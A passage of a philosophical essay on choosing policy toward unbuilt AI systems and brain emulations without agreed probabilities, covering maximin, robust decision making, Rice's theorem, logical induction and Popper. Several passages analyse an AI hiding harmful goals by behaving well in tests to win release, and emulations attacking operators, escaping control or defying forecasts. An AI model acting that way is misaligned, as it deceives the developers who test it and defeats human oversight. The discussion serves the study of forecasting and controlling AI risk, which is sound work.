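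A policy's regret in a given state is the best result any policy would have had in that state minus the policy's own result. If the system is safe, the best result is 100, so the regrets are 0, 40 and 100. If it is unsafe, the best result is 0, and the regrets are 1,000, 40 and 0. The minimax regret rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. It is usually credited to Savage, whose theorem supports single probabilities. Under this rule, the government builds with staged checks, for which the largest regret is 40.

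The rules disagree because maximin ignores what a cautious government gives up. Even if a safe system were worth a million instead of 100, maximin would still favour not building it. Minimax regret counts the lost benefit, but removing an option the government would not have chosen can reverse the choice between the other two. Suppose the staged policy would lose 80 instead of 40 if the system were unsafe. Its largest regret would be 80, compared with 100 for not building, so minimax regret would still favour the staged policy. If parliament then outlawed building without checks, the best available result with a safe system would fall from 100 to 60. The largest regret from not building would also fall to 60, so the rule would now favour not building.

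If p is the probability that the system is unsafe, the expected values in the original table are 100 − 1,100p for building now, 60 − 100p for staged checks and 0 for not building. Building now is best when p is below 4%, staged checks between 4% and 60%, and not building above 60%. A government that follows maximin here acts as if p were at least 60%. Defenders of maximin can answer that the government has no such opinion, since the same rule would imply a different figure if the payoffs changed. Critics would say that the rule is flawed because the implied probability changes with the payoffs.

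### Sunstein on worst cases

In *Maximin*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2020) called the maximin rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, because it is likely to reduce well-being, but thought it attractive under some conditions. One of them is Knightian uncertainty, which Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, limits to cases where people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them.

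Sunstein separates pure uncertainty from uncertainty within bounds. If experts can say only that p lies between 10% and 30%, staged checks are best throughout that range, and the government needs no special rule. He thinks most regulatory problems are like this and that pure uncertainty is "pretty rare". When it does occur, he rejects the old advice to treat every possibility as equally likely. That advice would set p at 50% in the table and favour staged checks, but a government with no reason to prefer any probability can't justify choosing 50%.

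The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin made sense when three conditions held together: the chooser can't estimate the probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the alternatives. Stephen Gardiner used these conditions to defend a precautionary principle for environmental policy. In his example, one option leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. With no idea of the odds, most people would take the second. Gardiner added that the threat has to be realistic.

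One obvious objection is that these conditions make maximin trivial, since nobody needs a theory to justify giving up almost nothing to avoid a disaster. Sunstein agrees that real disputes are rarely so easy. Eliminating the worst that AI might do would also mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. He therefore drops the requirement that people care little about the gains, and instead asks how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people lose by avoiding it. Suppose a technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or, at worst, lose $10 million. Under maximin, the government would ban it, but Sunstein thinks a government that can easily absorb the loss might reasonably allow it.

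His questions also lead to a sensible choice among the three policies. Moving from building now to staged checks improves the worst outcome by 960 and gives up at most 40. Moving from staged checks to not building improves it by only 40 and gives up as much as 60. The first step looks worthwhile and the second doubtful, even to someone with no estimate of p. But the government has to know roughly how large each gain and loss would be, and for a system that doesn't exist, that may be as hard to estimate as a probability.

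Economists have long objected that maximin requires infinite aversion to risk, because a person who followed it would refuse a near-certain fortune to avoid a one-in-a-million disaster. Sunstein answers that this example includes probabilities, which the chooser is supposed to lack. Milton Friedman, following Savage, denied that people ever lack them, since we can treat anyone as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Sunstein replies that someone could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, and that the dogs can still face real uncertainty. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that choices reveal objective probabilities, but it doesn't refute the weaker claim that Savage's followers need, which is only that consistent choices fit some probability.

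Sunstein also worries that maximin could misdirect spending in a society that faces many dangers at once. Suppose a country faces twenty potential catastrophes to which it can't assign probabilities, and twenty other hazards that are extremely bad but not catastrophic, some of which have a 90% chance of happening. A government that applied maximin might spend everything on the first group and have nothing left for hazards that are very likely to occur.

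He concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's and people can avoid it without giving up a great deal. He thinks the hardest cases require judgement that decision theory can't supply, and he calls his closing paragraphs a "(mildly desperate) request for help". He still thinks strong protective measures are reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability when waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he accepts the risk that people will take too many precautions.

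### Catastrophe on both sides

Caution can be dangerous too. Sunstein argued in *The Paralyzing Principle* that because there are risks on every side, taking precautions against all of them would forbid every step, "including no step at all". Maximin avoids complete paralysis because it always allows the policy with the least bad worst case, but it cannot choose between policies whose worst cases are equally bad.

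Brain emulations could present such a choice. If people build them, the emulations might turn hostile and destroy humanity. If people don't, they might later lose control of an AI system that friendly emulations could have helped them restrain. Suppose that building has a value of −1,000 if emulations would be hostile and 100 if they would be friendly, and that not building has a value of 0 if they would be hostile and −1,000 if they would be friendly. The worst outcome is −1,000 for both options, so maximin favours neither. Minimax regret favours building, because the largest regret from building is 1,000, compared with 1,100 from not building. But this difference comes entirely from the modest benefit of 100, and the rule would favour building even if people had good reason to expect hostile emulations.

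Building has the higher expected value if the probability of hostility is below about 52%. The government therefore needs little more than an opinion about which disaster is more likely, and people can often form one without giving a number. Defenders of choosing without probabilities can accept this requirement because it is weaker than requiring a precise credence, but it is still a judgement about probability, and the decision here depends on it.

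### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed robust decision making for problems where people can't agree on the probabilities or on the right model. Analysts start with the policies and search many simulated futures for the conditions under which each one fails, whereas they usually agree on assumptions first and then rank the policies. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert 2025) presents the wider family of such methods as a way to repair conversations between experts, officials and the public.

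*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) describes an early application by Robalino and Lempert, who compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for cleaner technology and a combination of the two. They built a computer model of people and firms choosing how to get their energy, and used data and economic theory to limit the model's uncertain inputs to plausible ranges. There were far too many combinations of input values to test, so they used a search algorithm to select 1,611 to represent the rest.

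Next, they identified the five inputs that mattered most to the decision and calculated each policy's regret as those inputs varied. The combined policy could do better than the tax alone if energy users had different preferences and either the new technologies became cheaper as more people used them or early users learned a lot from trying them. The method's last step is to search the full range of inputs for counterexamples. If analysts find any, they can revise the policies and repeat the process.

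An analyst using this method on the three policies would vary how often staged checks miss a danger and how much damage it does before anyone notices, instead of assuming that the checks limit the loss from an unsafe system to 40. Staged checks would have the smallest maximum regret only while this loss stays below 100. If it could reach 150, minimax regret, like maximin, would favour not building the system. The government would then know that its policy depends on how well the checks limit the loss, and could test them before relying on them.

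That is useful whether or not the government accepts any particular decision rule. BSPS's *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* asks whether we should treat such methods as new criteria for what makes a decision right. They are easier to defend as a way for institutions to find weaknesses in their plans.

For unbuilt AI systems, the difficulty is building a realistic model. Robalino and Lempert could draw on data about energy use and economic growth, but nobody has comparable data on how people might lose control of an AI system. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* describes existing AI scenarios as "much more illustrative than comprehensive". Simulating thousands of futures doesn't help much if they all share a mistaken assumption about how the system would behave.

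### Which scenarios count

The main objection to these methods is that people need probabilities to choose the scenarios. Gardiner requires threats to be realistic, which excludes disasters too improbable to take seriously and so sets an unstated minimum probability. Under maximin, a disaster just below that minimum has no effect on the decision, but it could determine the whole decision if it were slightly more probable.

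Defenders can reply that it is often easier to judge whether a danger is plausible than to give its probability, but people may not be able to do even this for extinction from AI. If "plausible" means more likely than one in a million, the typical respondent would have counted extinction as plausible in the Forecasting Research Institute's first survey of the public but not in the follow-up, which asked differently.

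Probabilities can also return when analysts count scenarios, because the number of scenarios written for each case can have the same effect as a probability. Mogensen and Thorstad raise the worry that a measure of how robust a policy is may really be a probability measure. Suppose a policy passes if its regret is at most 50. In the original table, staged checks pass whether the system is safe or unsafe, so the number of scenarios for each case doesn't matter. But if the limit is 30, staged checks fail in both cases, building now passes only if the system is safe, and not building passes only if it is unsafe. An analyst who writes ten safe scenarios and two unsafe ones will find that building now passes in ten of the twelve. If the numbers are reversed, not building passes in ten.

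Mogensen and Thorstad think the worry may be answerable. They also discuss why someone might look for a policy that is good enough in a wide range of scenarios instead of the best one. They compare this with approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. The comparison is more convincing if each scenario represents the view of some group of citizens, who all deserve an equal say, than if an analyst made up the scenarios.

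A more practical answer is to bring in probabilities at the end. Robalino and Lempert also mapped which policy did better under different probabilities of severe climate damage and of an economy that broke the classical assumptions about learning and returns to scale. The combined policy was preferable when both probabilities were moderate or large. The thresholds of 4% and 60% similarly show where the choice among the three AI policies changes, so someone who puts p at 10% and someone who puts it at 40% can see that they agree on what to do. Used this way, robust decision making is close to break-even analysis, and someone who believes in single probabilities has no reason to object to it.

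Carpenter and colleagues also want probabilities, but from underwriters who work independently of whoever writes the scenarios. They think this could restrain both excessive pessimism and complacency, since underwriters can give a vivid but implausible story little weight. Maximin would either count the same story in full or exclude it.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor rejected extinction estimates as a guide to policy. In their 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology, they said governments should instead adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". Such a policy has a break-even probability of zero, because its other benefits already outweigh its drawbacks.

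In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should prefer policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, even if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. Their main aim is resilience, which they define, following Marchant and Stevens, as a system's capacity to deal with harm. A government pursuing resilience acts before a disaster to limit the damage from shocks it may not be able to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor think this suits AI better than risk analysis or precaution, because an AI system's risks are hard to identify before people start using it.

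They describe three kinds of "no regret" policy. Some strengthen society in general, for instance by protecting the free press. Others improve a government's ability to respond, by hiring technical experts or requiring AI developers to disclose more. The rest are more direct defences, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and incentives for software developers to use AI against cyberattacks.

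People with very different expectations could support many of these policies. *AI is not normal technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs, but allows that their policy conclusions may be correct. The agreement may be limited, since the paper also favours keeping the direction of AI under Western control, while Narayanan and Kapoor oppose export controls and other limits on who can obtain powerful systems.

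The phrase "no regret" also overstates the case for these policies, because they cost money, and how much to spend on each depends partly on how likely the harms are. A small team watching for AI systems that escape human control might be worth having on almost any estimate of the risk, but a large international agency would be harder to justify if the risk were negligible.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some policies would help in one future and do harm in another. If AI is a normal technology, releasing models openly helps defenders and prevents a few companies from gaining too much power. If superintelligent AI is coming, open release might make it impossible to control. Restricting access has the opposite advantages and dangers, and they doubt that compromise would work. No policy on this question is clearly good in both cases, yet they recommend that governments cautiously promote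 openness for now and prepare to change course if AI develops differently. To someone who thinks superintelligence is likely and may arrive with little warning, this recommendation seems to depend on a probability that Narayanan and Kapoor haven't stated.

Opponents of restrictions on AI models have an answer that doesn't depend on probabilities. They argue that restrictions would fail even if AI becomes superintelligent, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling. Restrictions would also leave many applications dependent on the same few models, so one flaw could affect them all. If this argument is right, openness is better whether or not AI becomes superintelligent. But restrictions that eventually fail might still delay the spread of capable models, and the value of that delay depends on how dangerous the models are.

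Being ready to change course also helps less with open models than with most policies, because nobody can recall a model once people around the world have copied it. A government that delays an open release for a year can still allow it later.

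## Whether the behaviour is unpredictable in principle

A government would have to choose without probabilities if no amount of evidence could ever support them. Most critics of AI forecasts don't claim that evidence never could. Narayanan and Kapoor think the evidence is missing now but accept that this could change. Other writers have looked for permanent obstacles in quantum physics, the theory of computation, the nature of intelligence and the growth of knowledge. If any of these obstacles is real, better tests and longer track records won't help.

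### Knightian freedom

Ordinary randomness does not rule out meaningful probabilities. Nobody can predict when a particular radium atom will decay, but about 400 in every million do so each year, so a forecaster who gives each atom a 0.04% chance of decaying within a year will be well calibrated. The weather is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in its present state grow into large ones, but meteorologists still give reliable probabilities of rain.

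In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the essay that led to his dispute with Yudkowsky about betting odds, Aaronson describes a stronger kind of unpredictability, which he calls Knightian freedom. A system has it if no outside observer could predict even the probabilities of its behaviour. Because some observers can predict a system better than others, he imagines the best observer that the laws of physics allow, who may do anything except destroy the system. He thinks human beings might be free in this sense, but he is sceptical and claims only that the idea is sensible and that evidence could refute it.

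One way to predict a person's choices would be to copy their brain in every detail, run many copies and count how often they make each choice. If the details that matter are quantum, the no-cloning theorem rules out exact copies.

The simplest quantum system, a qubit, has a state that we can write as a|0⟩ + b|1⟩. In the simplest case a and b are ordinary numbers, and someone who measures the qubit gets 0 with probability a² and 1 with probability b². Suppose a machine can copy a qubit in state |0⟩ and a qubit in state |1⟩. Quantum processes are linear, so if we feed the machine a combination of the two states, it produces the same combination of the two results, which is a|00⟩ + b|11⟩. But two genuine copies would be in the state

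(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩)(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩) = a²|00⟩ + ab|01⟩ + ab|10⟩ + b²|11⟩

The two expressions agree only if a or b is zero, so no machine can copy every unknown quantum state. Measuring the qubit doesn't reveal a and b either, because a measurement gives a single 0 or 1 and disturbs the state.

This alone leaves only ordinary randomness, because an observer who knows how someone prepared the qubit can calculate the probability of each result without copying anything. Aaronson therefore adds the idea of a freebit, a qubit whose state nobody can describe even with a probability distribution. An observer could say only that the probability of a freebit giving 1 is somewhere between 0 and 1. A freebit would date from the beginning of the universe and would have left no record from which an observer could work out its state. Radiation left over from the Big Bang might carry such qubits.

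### What the brain would have to be like

Freebits make a person unpredictable only if they affect what the person does. A freebit might change whether a channel in a neuron's membrane opens, which might change whether the neuron fires. The brain would then have to amplify that difference into a different decision quickly enough to matter.

For a person's behaviour to be unpredictable in principle, the brain also has to lack what Aaronson calls a "clean digital abstraction layer". A computer has such a layer because the exact voltage in a transistor doesn't matter as long as it is clearly high or clearly low, so anyone can copy a program by copying its 0s and 1s and ignoring the physics underneath. Neurons may have a similar layer. If so, a copy of their connections and firing rules would give the right probability for everything the person might do, and a scanner could treat the quantum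 details as noise. Scientific American's *Free Will and Quantum Clones* similarly argues that a computer could predict most of a person's decisions if the mind is mostly classical.

Aaronson thinks nobody knows which kind of brain we have. He would give up the freebit picture if outside observers could predict the probabilities of a brain's behaviour as well as they can for a digital computer with a random-number generator. He would also have to give it up if all the quantum events that sway our decisions came from sources with known statistics, or if cosmologists found that the early universe left no freebits.

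People are fairly predictable. Aaronson agrees, for example, that the head of General Motors is very unlikely to arrive at work naked. He imagines a machine that correctly predicts what most people will eat and which films they will watch, but regularly fails to predict the decisions that change their lives. He thinks most people would still feel free if such a machine existed. An emulated person's decision to turn against their operators would be life-changing, so a record of predicting their small choices might be weak evidence about it.

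Even then, a forecaster might have some basis for a probability. We can rarely tell who will commit a murder, but in a large and peaceful country the number of murders doesn't change much from one year to the next. Someone who knows only that a person comes from that population has good grounds for assigning a low probability to that person committing murder. This probability isn't arbitrary, even though freebits might prevent anyone from improving on it for some individuals.

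### Copying an emulation

A digital emulation has a digital layer by design, whether or not brains have one. Its operators can save its state, copy it and run it again. With the same inputs and random seed, it will do the same thing each time. Runs with different seeds will show how often it does each thing. If it never tries to escape in 1,000 such runs, the operators can be 95% confident that the rate of escape attempts under those conditions is below about 0.3%, since 0.997^1000 is about 0.05.

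Attaching a source of Knightian uncertainty to the computer wouldn't change this much. Aaronson discusses a digital AI that takes unpredictable input from a gerbil. The animal and the program are easy to separate, so anyone can copy the program and study how it responds to each input. Suppose an emulation cooperates 99% of the time when it receives a 0 from a freebit and 95% when it receives a 1. Nobody can give a probability for the input, but the probability of cooperation still lies between 95% and 99%.

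Aaronson's argument therefore gives us more reason to withhold probabilities about biological people than about emulations. It could still make it harder to predict an emulation from the life of the person scanned. If freebits shape that person's decisions, no scan can capture those freebits, and the engineers will have to use ordinary random numbers instead. Aaronson distinguishes simulating a particular brain from simulating something brain-like that could pass for human in conversation, and the engineers might achieve only the second. He also asks whether a predictor is allowed to replace each neuron with a microchip that does the same job, and how anyone would establish that the microchip did. The builders of the first emulation will have to establish that it does the same job as the whole brain.

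Researchers can rerun an emulation to measure its behaviour only once it exists. The possibility of measuring it later removes the objection that the behaviour is unpredictable in principle, but doesn't give a probability before then.

### Rice's theorem

Another objection starts from the fact that an emulation or an AI system is a computer program. Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Rice proved in the early 1950s, applies to any property that concerns what a program does, not how it is written, and that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly determine for every possible program, in finite time, whether it has such a property. "Never attacks its operators" is a property of this kind.

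A perfect checker would report whether any given program will ever send an "attack" command. If we had one, we could use it to find out whether any program P finishes. We would write a new program that runs P in isolation and then, once P finishes, sends the command. The new program would send the command only if P finishes, so checking it would tell us whether P does. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

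The theorem shows that no single method works for every program, but a particular program may still be predictable. If a program consists of a single instruction to print 0, anyone can prove that it will never attack. Engineers can write programs in restricted ways that make such proofs possible, or use a checker that sometimes returns "don't know". Aaronson points out that for most programs people write, it is easy to tell whether they will finish, even though no method can tell for all programs.

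The theorem also doesn't apply to questions with a deadline. We can find out whether an emulation with a given starting state and inputs will attack within its first trillion steps by running it for a trillion steps. There may be no quicker way to be certain, which is a difficulty for anyone who wants to know before running it. But a forecaster can give a probability of 3% without being certain, just as mathematicians are often 97% confident of statements they can't prove.

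Behaviour is harder to forecast when the system can learn of the forecast and act against it. An emulated person who learns that the operators expect obedience might rebel to prove them wrong, and a programmer could write a program that reads any forecast about itself and does the opposite. No "yes" or "no" announced to such a program would be correct. The forecaster can keep the forecast private, though, and Aaronson notes that limits on computation don't prevent an outside observer with enough computing power from predicting a program.

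### Logical induction

It is still unclear what 3% could mean here. Once we fix the program, its inputs and its random seed, logic determines what it will do, and the ordinary laws of probability don't allow uncertainty about logic. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. That follows from the rules of arithmetic, so anything implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 should therefore be certain of the digit, and giving it a probability of 10% breaks the laws. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) concludes that probabilities obeying these laws describe only what a reasoner would know after thinking forever. They don't help with a computation that needs more computing power than we have.

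Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, solve part of this problem by weakening the betting argument of Ramsey and de Finetti. They too treat probabilities as prices, in a market where a share in each mathematical statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. They call a reasoner a logical inductor if no trader with a limited tolerance for losses can make unlimited profits from the reasoner's prices using a strategy that a computer can work out efficiently. This is a weaker requirement than that no set of bets could exploit the prices.

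Suppose a reasoner sets a price of 30 cents on shares that pay $1 if a statement of the form "this digit of pi is a 7" is true, for a series of digits too far along to calculate in time. A trader who sells one share for each digit will have to pay out $1 about a tenth of the time, for an average profit of 20 cents a share. The trader could go on making money forever, so a logical inductor has to move its prices towards 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that does this by tracking a growing collection of trading strategies and setting prices each day that prevent them from exploiting the market, while a slower process proves theorems one at a time.

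"Logical Induction" proves that if the digits look random to every efficient strategy, the inductor's probabilities approach 10%. It also proves a form of calibration. Among statements to which the inductor gives a probability of about 80%, the proportion that are true approaches 80% if it converges.

Some true statements have no proof. If "this program never attacks" were one of them, a market that paid only when somebody proved a statement would price the chance that it is provable, not the chance that it is true. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains how logical induction avoids this by valuing a trader's shares under every assignment of true and false that is consistent with what the theorem prover has shown so far. Every such assignment makes either the statement or its negation true, so a share in the statement and a share in its negation are together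 worth $1, even if nobody ever proves either.

This answers the objection that a fixed program leaves no room for probabilities, but it is far from a practical forecasting method. Garrabrant and his co-authors describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", because it uses its resources inefficiently and its good properties appear only in the long run. An inductor could assign any probability today and still meet the criterion, since changing its probabilities on a finite number of days makes no difference. The criterion therefore doesn't determine whether 3% is a better answer than 60% for one program on one date. Applying it also requires us to write down the program, which we can't do for an unbuilt system.

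Their calibration results include a warning that applies to tests on many copies of the same system. They describe statements grouped into ever larger clusters. The statements in a cluster are either all true or all false, depending on a digit of pi that nobody can predict, so the right probability for each is 50%. But if a cluster of a billion statements turns out to be true, the reasoner will have given 50% to a billion true statements and will look badly miscalibrated. The behaviour of a million copies of an emulation could be correlated in the same way if they start from the same state and receive similar instructions. They might all obey or all rebel, and the million results would be little better than one result as a test of the forecaster's calibration.

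### Predicting a smarter agent

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge observed that authors have trouble writing about minds more intelligent than their own. Yudkowsky has often used chess to explain the difficulty. If you could always predict a much better player's moves, you could play just as well yourself. But you can still predict that the better player will beat you.

This second prediction can be quite precise. Under the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, someone rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of

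1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. At a difference of 400 points this is about 0.91, and at 800 points it is 0.99. The person making the forecast needs the two players' records but doesn't need to understand a single move.

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) presents the first half of the chess argument as a proof. He claims that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take to achieve its objectives, even if they know those objectives. If a person could predict all the system's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the assumption that it is smarter than any person.

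The proof assumes that whoever can predict a decision could have made it, which isn't always true. Someone with an exact copy of the system could run it on the same inputs and see what it does, without being as smart as the system. A person might also need a year to work out what the system decides in a second. And the proof leaves many individual decisions open to prediction. For example, a beginner who knows the rules of chess can predict a grandmaster's move when only one move is legal.

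Even if the proof is correct, it rules out only exact and reliable predictions of actions, not probabilities. Yampolskiy repeats it in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) but says that unpredictability still allows statistical analysis that does better than chance. He expects such analysis to perform worst with superintelligent systems in unfamiliar situations. He may be right, but his claim is about how good the estimates will be. The proof is weaker still for an emulation that runs fast but thinks like the person it copies, since other people can often predict that person quite well.

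In chess, knowing that a skilled player wants to win is enough to predict a win because the rules define winning exactly, the pieces start out equal, and nothing outside the board matters. Skill helps less in other settings. A genius can't beat a fair roulette wheel, and a grandmaster who starts without a queen will probably lose to another grandmaster. To predict that an AI system will achieve its goal, we therefore also need to know what obstacles it faces and how much intelligence can help overcome them.

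The goal also has to settle the question we are asking. We can expect a strong chess player to win without knowing whether they will sacrifice a rook. Similarly, someone who knows that an AI system is trying to raise a company's profits might confidently expect profits to rise without knowing whether the system will improve the products or commit fraud. Whether it will commit fraud may be the more important question for the people who run the company, and knowing the goal answers it only if nearly all the effective ways of raising profits involve fraud, or nearly none do.

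When we don't know an agent's goal, greater ability doesn't make the outcome easier to predict. Suppose a spectator thinks there is a 5% chance that someone has bribed a strong player to lose. The player wins 99% of the time when honest and 1% of the time when bribed, so the probability of a win is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 94%. If the player becomes so strong that they always get the result they want, the probability rises only to 95%, which is the chance that they haven't been bribed. For a sufficiently capable agent, the probability of an outcome is the probability that the agent wants it.

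The player's results in earlier rounds may not help the spectator, because a bribed player who has to reach the final will win those rounds too. An AI system with harmful goals might likewise behave well in tests if it expected good behaviour to lead its developers to release it. If it would behave equally well in the tests whatever its goals were, passing them shouldn't change anyone's probability that the goals are harmful. This is a much better reason for doubt than Yampolskiy's proof, but developers might still get evidence about the system's goals by looking inside it or finding tests that it doesn't recognise as tests.

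### Popper on future knowledge

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of human history, because it depends heavily on the growth of knowledge and no scientific method can predict how our own knowledge will grow. Anyone who knew today what people will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. He thought the same limit applied to a calculating machine, which can't produce its future results before working them out.

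The behaviour of a future AI system may depend on a training method that nobody has invented, and the risk it poses may depend on whether somebody discovers a way to control it. A forecaster can't describe those discoveries in advance.

But we can expect a discovery without knowing what it will contain. In 1990 a mathematician could have said there was a good chance that someone would prove Fermat's Last Theorem within fifty years, without knowing how the proof would go. Popper himself accepted some social predictions, such as an economist's prediction that certain developments will occur under certain conditions. He was arguing against the belief that history follows laws from which we can predict its future course.

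Popper's premise is also compatible with assigning a probability now to something we will learn later. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% probability that a planned system will disobey its developers, and knows that next year's research will either raise the figure to 50% or lower it to 2%, but not which. They should give the first result a probability of one in six, because 1/6 × 50% + 5/6 × 2% is 10%. If they thought it more likely than that, their current estimate should already be above 10%.

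Popper's argument does weaken forecasts that depend on many discoveries in a row. A forecaster estimating the chance that people will find a way to control superintelligent AI in time can hardly avoid asking how often researchers have solved comparable problems by a deadline. Choosing the comparable problems raises the reference class difficulty again. The argument is weaker against forecasts about the behaviour of a system that developers will train next year by familiar methods.

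### Whether possible futures have probabilities

Vaden Masrani thinks people should criticise proposals instead of maximising expected value. In *against longtermism*, he makes a mathematical objection to a calculation by Greaves and MacAskill. They defend longtermism, the view that we should choose mainly by the effects on the far future. Their calculation supposes that $1 billion of grants would reduce the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 0.001%, and that a quadrillion people are still to come. A donor named Shivani who gives $10,000 pays for a hundred-thousandth of the grants. She therefore lowers the probability by 1 in 10 billion, which is equivalent to saving 100,000 lives.

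Masrani replies in *A response to the EA forum (part 2/4)* that the expected value of the future is undefined because the set of all possible futures is infinite. In the discussion of *A case against strong longtermism*, he says that Shivani is comparing the three lives a more ordinary donation might save with "NaN" ("not a number"), the label a computer gives to the result of a meaningless calculation.

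We can, however, assign probabilities to infinitely many outcomes. If we toss a fair coin until it lands heads, the number of tosses could be any positive whole number. The probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and they add up to 1. We can't give every whole number the same probability, because the total would be zero if that probability were zero and infinite if it were any larger. So Masrani can justifiably say that there is no obvious way to spread probability over infinitely many possible futures, but not that there is no way at all.

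Forecasters don't need to assign a probability to every complete future. A thrown die can follow infinitely many paths through the air, but we group them into six results and give each a probability of 1/6. Similarly, we can divide all possible futures into those in which the first emulation tries to escape during its first month and those in which it doesn't, and give the first group a probability of p and the second 1 − p. We can use more groups if we need them, including one for everything else that might happen.

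Masrani could answer that the die's symmetry and the results of past throws justify 1/6, while nothing similar justifies a value for p. That would be a reasonable objection, but it is the one Narayanan and Kapoor make about evidence. It would apply equally if there were only two possible futures, so it doesn't depend on infinite sets.

His argument about expected values is stronger. Suppose that with probability 1/2ⁿ the future has a value of 2ⁿ, counted as good if n is odd and bad if n is even. The probabilities are well defined, and the chance of a bad future is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. But each possibility contributes either +1 or −1 to the expected value, and the sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … does not converge. Someone who puts no limit on how good or bad the future could be may therefore have a probability for every event and still be unable to compute an expected value. Dividing futures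 into those with and without extinction doesn't remove the problem, because the expected value of the futures without extinction may also be undefined.

That is a serious difficulty for longtermists who count every future life without limit. A government that compares the cost of a safety test with the deaths of people now living doesn't face it. The loss can't exceed about eight billion lives, so the expected loss must lie between zero and about eight billion.

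## What can be known about a brain emulation before one exists

The person whose brain engineers plan to scan has a long record of behaviour that forecasters can study before the emulation exists. An AI system trained from scratch has no such predecessor, so emulations might be easier to forecast. Whether they are depends on how much of the person the emulation preserves and on how people behave in circumstances that nobody has yet experienced.

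### The person as a reference class

The researcher Carl Shulman argued in 2010 that emulations are a tiny fraction of the possible designs for AI, and that we are less uncertain about them than about whatever other kind of AI might come first. Some of the other designs may be easier to make safe than an emulation, and some much harder. Someone who doesn't know which design will arrive needs a wide range of probabilities, but for emulations they can draw on existing knowledge of human behaviour.

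Something we understand well can still be dangerous, as tigers are, so Shulman also gave reasons to expect emulations to be safer. A company in a hurry may build an AI system that is capable but unsafe. He thought emulation was closer to all or nothing, because a copy that works at all should have roughly the motives of the original. The brain's tangled design might also make it hard for an emulation to improve itself quickly. And because emulations would be easy to copy, institutions could keep their motives stable, perhaps by restoring an earlier version.

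The claim that emulation is all or nothing is the weakest of these. Neurologists have described patients who kept a normal IQ after frontal lobe damage but became reckless or callous, so a flawed copy might reason well but lack the original's character. Shulman allowed for some damage of this kind but expected it to matter less than the shortcuts that other AI developers take. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) is more sceptical and concludes that emulations "aren't obviously more trustworthy than AI".

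A simple formula shows how much the person's record can tell us. Let h be the probability of hostile behaviour that we would infer from the person's life so far. Let f be the probability that the copying or the new circumstances change the person in some way that matters, and q the probability of hostile behaviour if they do. The probability that the emulation turns hostile is then

(1 − f)h + fq

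If h is 0.1%, f is 20% and q is 10%, the result is about 2.1%. Choosing someone for whom h is zero would lower it only to 2%. A good record is therefore valuable mainly if f is small, and we can't learn from the record how small f is.

### Where human evidence runs out

Some changes an emulated person would undergo resemble things that have happened to people. The nearest evidence about copying errors comes from strokes, head injuries and drugs. A stroke damages one area, though, while a mistake in the scanning software might make every synapse of a certain type slightly too strong. A drug is probably a better comparison because it also acts throughout the brain, but we know of no drug that would exactly reproduce the effect of an unknown software error.

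An emulation would also have a simulated or robotic body, with different senses and perhaps no hormones unless engineers model them. People who are paralysed, blind or deaf show that someone can keep their character after losing much of their movement or sensation. But their brains still receive signals of hunger and fear from a living body, so their experience is weaker evidence about losing all such signals at once.

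To an emulation running at a thousand times human speed, an operator's five-second answer would seem to take 83 minutes. We have evidence about isolation from prisoners in solitary confinement and crews wintering in Antarctica, some of whom suffer badly from it. An emulation with others running at the same speed might not be lonely. But we have no evidence about anyone's character after 500 years, because nobody has lived for more than about 120.

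We know almost nothing about how a person would treat an exact copy of themselves. Identical twins share their genes, but they have different memories and don't both start out with a claim to the same property. Self-modification has closer human parallels, such as education, psychiatric drugs and addiction. These usually work slowly or wear off, whereas an emulation might change its own motives in an afternoon and then no longer want to change them back.

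Evidence about how people handle sudden power is the most plentiful, because historians have studied rulers, officials and conquerors for centuries. Much of it is discouraging, but most of these people sought power, and a laboratory could choose to emulate someone who hadn't. The operators could also limit what the emulation controls, so how much power it has would be partly their decision.

Human evidence is useful for understanding some of these changes individually. But an emulation might undergo all of them in its first week, and we can't learn from any human case how they would interact.

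### How much of the brain to copy

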